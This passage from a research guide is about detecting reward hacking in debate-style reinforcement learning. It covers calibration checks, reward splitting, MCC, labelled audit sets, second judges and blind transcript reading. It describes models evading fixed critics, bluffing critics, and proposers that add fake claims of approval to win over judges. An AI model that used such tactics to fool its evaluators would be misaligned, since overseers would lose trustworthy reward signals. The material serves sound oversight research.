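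| Debater's ability at the start | Well above the judge's | Slightly below the judge's |
| Judge | Answers in one word | Reasons, then votes eight times |
| Critiques behind each score | 50 | 1 |
| Effect of optimisation | Selects among existing answers | Changes how the model writes |

Optimisation strength is probably the most important difference. A fixed critic always misses the same kinds of error, and a proposer that trains for long enough can learn to make them. Best-of-N with at most 20 draws gives the proposer little opportunity to learn this. Arcadia Alignment suggests that optimising the critic may matter only once the proposer starts to exploit the fixed one.

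Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, provide some evidence that a fixed critic becomes less accurate as a model trains against it. Their critic names a fact that may be false or a test that a program may fail, and an external checker decides whether the critic is right. When they trained a code-writing model against a fixed critic, the share of the critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. When the critic trained alongside the model, the share stayed above 39%. The model's score on a standard programming benchmark rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the fixed critic and to 93.3% with the trained one.

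Wu and colleagues saw a different kind of evasion when models wrote short biographies. The fixed critic led to a slightly higher proportion of correct facts (82.5% against 81.7%), but the model achieved this by writing less. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts, compared with 21.6 when the critic was trained and 19.6 before any training.

These results support training the critic, but the external checker makes the problem easier. The critic earns a reward only by identifying a real failure, so it gains nothing by bluffing. If a language model decides who wins, training can make the critic better at both finding errors and bluffing. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the benefit outweighed the harm only when the critic had a word limit.

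The critics' ability may also have mattered. In the tests of five pairings, debate helped only when the critic classified answers better than the judge did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably met this condition from the start. A fixed critic at the level of the untrained Gemini model might not have met it, since that model was initially no better than the judge at solving the problems. Training could have made the critic better than the judge at classifying answers.

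The prompts and the scoring are simpler possible explanations. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede, while Google DeepMind's default prompt instructed the critic to confirm solutions it thought were correct. If the fixed critics had that prompt, they may often have assured the judge that a wrong answer was correct. A single weak critique could also determine the reward at Google DeepMind, whereas Arcadia Alignment averaged over 50 critiques.

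Later work has not resolved the disagreement. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), one model answers a question, argues against its own answer and then decides whether to change it. Only the answering turns are trained, and the reward comes from reference answers, not from a judge. As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have compared fixed and trained critics in reinforcement learning using the same task, prompts and fallible judge.

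It might also be enough to train the critic for only part of the run. Kenton and colleagues tested proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training against each other. The critic improved clearly during roughly the first quarter of training, and the proposer during the first 40%. After that, neither made consistent progress against the other. An experimenter could freeze the critic once it stops improving and use the whole batch to train the proposer. However, the proposer might then learn to evade the frozen critic's objections.

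## Telling better answers from a more lenient judge

When the judge's average probability rises during training, the proposer's answers may have improved, or the judge may be accepting more wrong ones. The reward curve looks the same in both cases.

To tell better answers from a more lenient judge, the experimenter sets aside some questions with known answers. At regular checkpoints, the proposer answers them, the critic responds as it does in training, and the judge gives each answer a probability. The experimenter compares the average probability with the share of correct answers, checks which answers gained probability, and counts the judge's errors in each direction.

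These comparisons require the judge's probability itself, because the logged reward may be its logarithm or may include penalties for formatting and length, as it did for Kenton and colleagues.

Tricks that fool the judge carry over to new questions, so reward can rise misleadingly even on questions kept out of training. A small gap between training and held-out reward, normally a good sign in machine learning, therefore doesn't show that the answers have improved.

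### Comparing average probability with accuracy

If a judge is calibrated, its mean probability must equal the share of answers that are correct. With *p* for the judge's probability and *y* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, calibration means that E[*y* | *p*] = *p*. Taking the average of both sides gives

E[*y*] = E[*p*].

A judge that was calibrated at the start is no longer calibrated on the current answers if its mean probability has risen but accuracy has not. Afrin and Shihab prove that the calibration error is at least the difference between accuracy and the mean probability. The error can be larger than this difference, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the difference but not in the calibration error.

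The test works in one direction only, because a judge can pass it and still give wrong probabilities. In a counterexample by Afrin and Shihab, a judge gives half of the answers a probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75, but 75% of the first group and 25% of the second are correct. The mean probability and the accuracy are both 0.50, yet the judge is off by 0.50 in both groups. In *Calibration*, a guide to medical prediction models, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) call agreement between the two averages "mean calibration" and rank it as the least strict of four levels.

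A judge may start out too strict, giving a mean probability of 0.55 when 70% of the answers are correct. If the mean rises to 0.70, that mean matches the share of correct answers, but the increase may have gone mostly to wrong answers.

In assigned-answer self-play, the judge's probabilities for the two debaters' answers always add up to 1, so the debaters' mean reward stays at 0.50 whatever they learn. Experimenters have to track the judge's accuracy instead.

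### Splitting the reward

The mean reward of a proposer that receives the judge's probability is

*a* × *c*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *c*₀,

where *a* is the proposer's accuracy, *c*₁ is the judge's mean confidence in correct answers and *c*₀ is its mean confidence in wrong ones. Here is an invented example.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Mean confidence in correct answers | 0.85 | 0.95 |
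| Mean confidence in wrong answers | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Mean reward | 0.715 | 0.916 |

Before training, the reward is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.715, close to the accuracy of 0.70. After training, the reward is 0.66 × 0.95 + 0.34 × 0.85 = 0.916, but the accuracy is 0.66. The judge's calibration error must now be at least the difference, 0.256.

The reward rose by 0.201. The fall in accuracy alone would have lowered it by 0.018. Higher confidence in correct answers added 0.066, and higher confidence in wrong answers added 0.153, about three quarters of the rise. Applying the changes in a different order alters these amounts slightly, but higher confidence in wrong answers still accounts for most of the rise.

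The difference between *c*₁ and *c*₀ is how much more reward a correct answer earns, on average, than a wrong one. It fell from 0.45 before training to 0.10 afterwards. If it reached zero, the proposer would gain nothing on average by being right.

The difference in average score between correct and incorrect answers is best calculated separately for each question, because reinforcement learning often compares several answers to the same question. A judge could score all answers to easy questions high and all answers to hard ones low. Correct answers would then have a higher average score overall, even if the judge could not tell right from wrong on any single question.

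### Counting the judge's errors

A judge's mean confidence in wrong answers can rise because the proposer makes fewer obvious errors, even if the judge is no more lenient. Suppose that in every 100 answers, a proposer gives 20 that are obviously wrong and 10 that are subtly wrong, and the judge assigns them probabilities of being correct of 0.10 and 0.80 respectively. Its mean confidence in wrong answers is 0.33. If the proposer answers those 20 questions correctly instead, accuracy rises from 70% to 90% and mean confidence in wrong answers rises to 0.80, although the judge treats each kind of error as before.

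The share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted stays at 10%, so it avoids this problem. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses this kind of measure for each type of trick, and counts only the increase since the start of training so that the judge's initial errors aren't treated as exploitation.

Suppose the judge in the invented run above accepts an answer when it gives that answer a probability above 0.50. The first two rows show its verdicts on 1,000 answers before and after training. The third shows a different outcome, in which a critic has learned to make the judge reject almost every answer.

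| | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 600 | 100 | 90 | 210 | 0.55 |
| After training | 640 | 20 | 270 | 70 | 0.29 |
| Critic exploits the judge | 250 | 450 | 10 | 290 | 0.34 |

Wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 9% to 27% of all answers. Judge accuracy fell from 81% to 71%, only 5 percentage points above the 66% that accepting every answer would have given.

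The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Its formula is

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)),

where *TP* is the number of correct answers accepted, *FN* correct answers rejected, *FP* wrong answers accepted and *TN* wrong answers rejected. Before training, this gives (600 × 210 − 90 × 100) / √(690 × 700 × 300 × 310), or 0.55. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0.

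Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in their experiments as a fall in the judge's MCC. To reduce noise, they sum each of the four counts over a window of neighbouring training steps before calculating the MCC.

The MCC is high only if the judge does well on both correct and wrong answers. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) reports that ordinary accuracy can look too good when one class is much larger than the other. The MCC also detects the problem with the critic in the third row, which makes the judge reject 450 correct answers. In that case, the reward falls and the share of wrong answers accepted drops to 1%, so an experimenter who checked only for leniency would see an improvement.

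However, the MCC can also change when the judge's behaviour does not. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) shows that it depends on how common correct answers are. If a judge always accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, its MCC is 0.61 when half of the answers are correct and 0.49 when 90% are. If a proposer improved from 50% to 90% correct, the lower MCC would therefore make it look as if the proposer were exploiting the judge. Experimenters should also report how often the judge rejects correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. In the invented run, the judge's rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 70% to 21%, so the change in the proposer's accuracy can't explain the lower MCC.

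The MCC doesn't measure how confident the judge is. If the judge's confidence in an accepted wrong answer rises from 0.55 to 0.95, the MCC stays the same but the proposer's reward nearly doubles. The mean confidence in wrong answers does reflect this change.

### A small labelled audit set

On tasks where nobody knows the true answers, an experimenter can have experts check a small sample. A hundred checked answers would be enough to notice the problem in the invented run, because the gap between accuracy and the mean probability is 0.256, while the standard error at 66% accuracy is about 0.05. The experimenter could easily miss a gap of 0.05 with the same sample.

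More precise measurements need many more labels. Measuring accuracy to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 350 labelled answers. Afrin and Shihab's more cautious method, which allows for testing several corrections at once, takes 1,266. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases of each outcome for a precise calibration curve. At 66% accuracy, the experimenter would need almost 600 answers to find 200 wrong ones.

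When a judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, as is usual in scalable oversight, even the best method of combining its scores with true labels can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof of this by Dorner and colleagues.

An audit set also becomes less reliable if the experimenter keeps using it to adjust the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge prompt tuned on 15 cases agreed with human labels 80% of the time on those cases, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54. An experimenter therefore needs one set for adjustments and another for the final check. Neither set helps much if the questions experts can check are easier than the rest.

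### A second judge

A second judge that never provides the reward can score the same answers more cheaply than experts can. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models without debate to answer medical and scientific questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers against lists of criteria. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, scored answers to a separate set of questions.

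On the medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The second judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Yang and colleagues treat this divergence as the sign of exploitation, because a constant difference in strictness can't make one score rise while the other falls. They acknowledge that the second judge's errors could also change as the model's writing changes. They don't interpret the size of the gap, because one judge may simply be stricter.

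A second judge given the training judge's instructions may share the flaws in them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges that used the list of criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without the list preferred the original model's. A debate experiment could reduce this risk by showing the second judge only the proposer's answer, without the critique or the training judge's instructions.

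Agreement between judges can also come from shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, rather than the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

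The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

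Newer judges also tend to share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, although each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs of answers. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07. A frontier model may therefore be a useful monitor in experiments that train against a small judge, but less useful in those that train against another frontier model.

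Using a different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a typed decision model.

These studies measured errors on answers that nobody had optimised against the judges. Optimised answers may exploit errors that judges share. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which models trained against reasoning judges also fooled the judge that the researchers used as their standard, with a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test. The unseen judge that Arnesen and colleagues used could have been fooled in the same way.

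A second judge can also raise a false alarm. Kim and colleagues simulated judges that marked an answer correct if it matched their own answer. These judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. If a proposer becomes better than the second judge, that judge's score may stop rising even though the answers are still improving.

If an experimenter adds several judges, a simple average is usually the safest way to combine them. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared simple methods with a table that estimates a separate probability for each combination of verdicts. Seven judges that answer yes or no can produce 128 combinations, and a small labelled set has no examples of many of them. The simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons.

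### Blind reading and repeated style tests

Reading transcripts can reveal how a proposer is persuading the judge. The experimenter mixes transcripts from early and late in training and hides the training step, the reward and the verdict. Knowing that the judge gave an answer a probability of 0.98 could make a reader less critical of it. The reader decides whether each answer is correct and notes any recurring phrases or tactics.

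A model can do some of this reading. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an auditing agent without access to the judge flagged all six runs in which exploitation had occurred. Such an agent also needs to be tested on clean runs, because an agent that flagged every run would also have caught all six. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the training judge known biases, so researchers can test a detector knowing which tricks it should find.

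Human or model readers may believe the same false argument as the judge, and they can miss a trick that appears in only one answer in a thousand. Finding no exploits in a sample also doesn't show that the judge is safe to train against for longer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* describes a judge built with a deliberate loophole. Some models began exploiting it after 150 training steps, but a model with a different starting point used it in only 5 of 76,800 responses and never learned to exploit it.

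The fixed-content tests of length, tone and confidence also need repeating during training, using the proposer's latest answers. Rerunning the original test transcripts wouldn't show how the current proposer behaves, because the judge is fixed and would give them the same scores each time, apart from sampling noise. If those scores change clearly, someone has probably altered the judge model or its prompt.

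A useful version of the test removes whatever the proposer has learned to add. If blind readers find that the proposer now claims others have approved its solution, the experimenter deletes those claims and has the judge score the answers again. A fall in the mean probability from 0.92 to 0.75 would mean that the claims had raised the mean reward by 0.17. The test works only for features that someone has noticed and can remove without changing the argument. It would not detect a false step in a proof, because correcting the step changes the content.

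### Signs and responses

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The judge's mean probability rises but accuracy on labelled answers does not | Split the reward into confidence in correct and wrong answers; return to the checkpoint with the highest labelled accuracy |
| A growing share of all answers are wrong and accepted | Pause training, read those answers, and change the judge or strengthen the critic |
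| The judge rejects more correct answers, or the critic wins almost every debate | Limit the critic's length or change its reward |
| The MCC falls but both of the judge's error rates are steady | Continue, because the proposer's accuracy has probably changed |
| The training judge's score rises while the second judge's falls | Have experts label answers on which the two disagree |
| Both judges' scores rise but labelled accuracy falls | Trust the labels and replace the second judge with a less similar one |
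| The judge's responses become much shorter, or the proposer's answers start to look alike | Read early and late transcripts blind |
| Removing a phrase or style from current answers lowers their scores | Remove that feature before the judge reads the answers, then repeat the test later in training |
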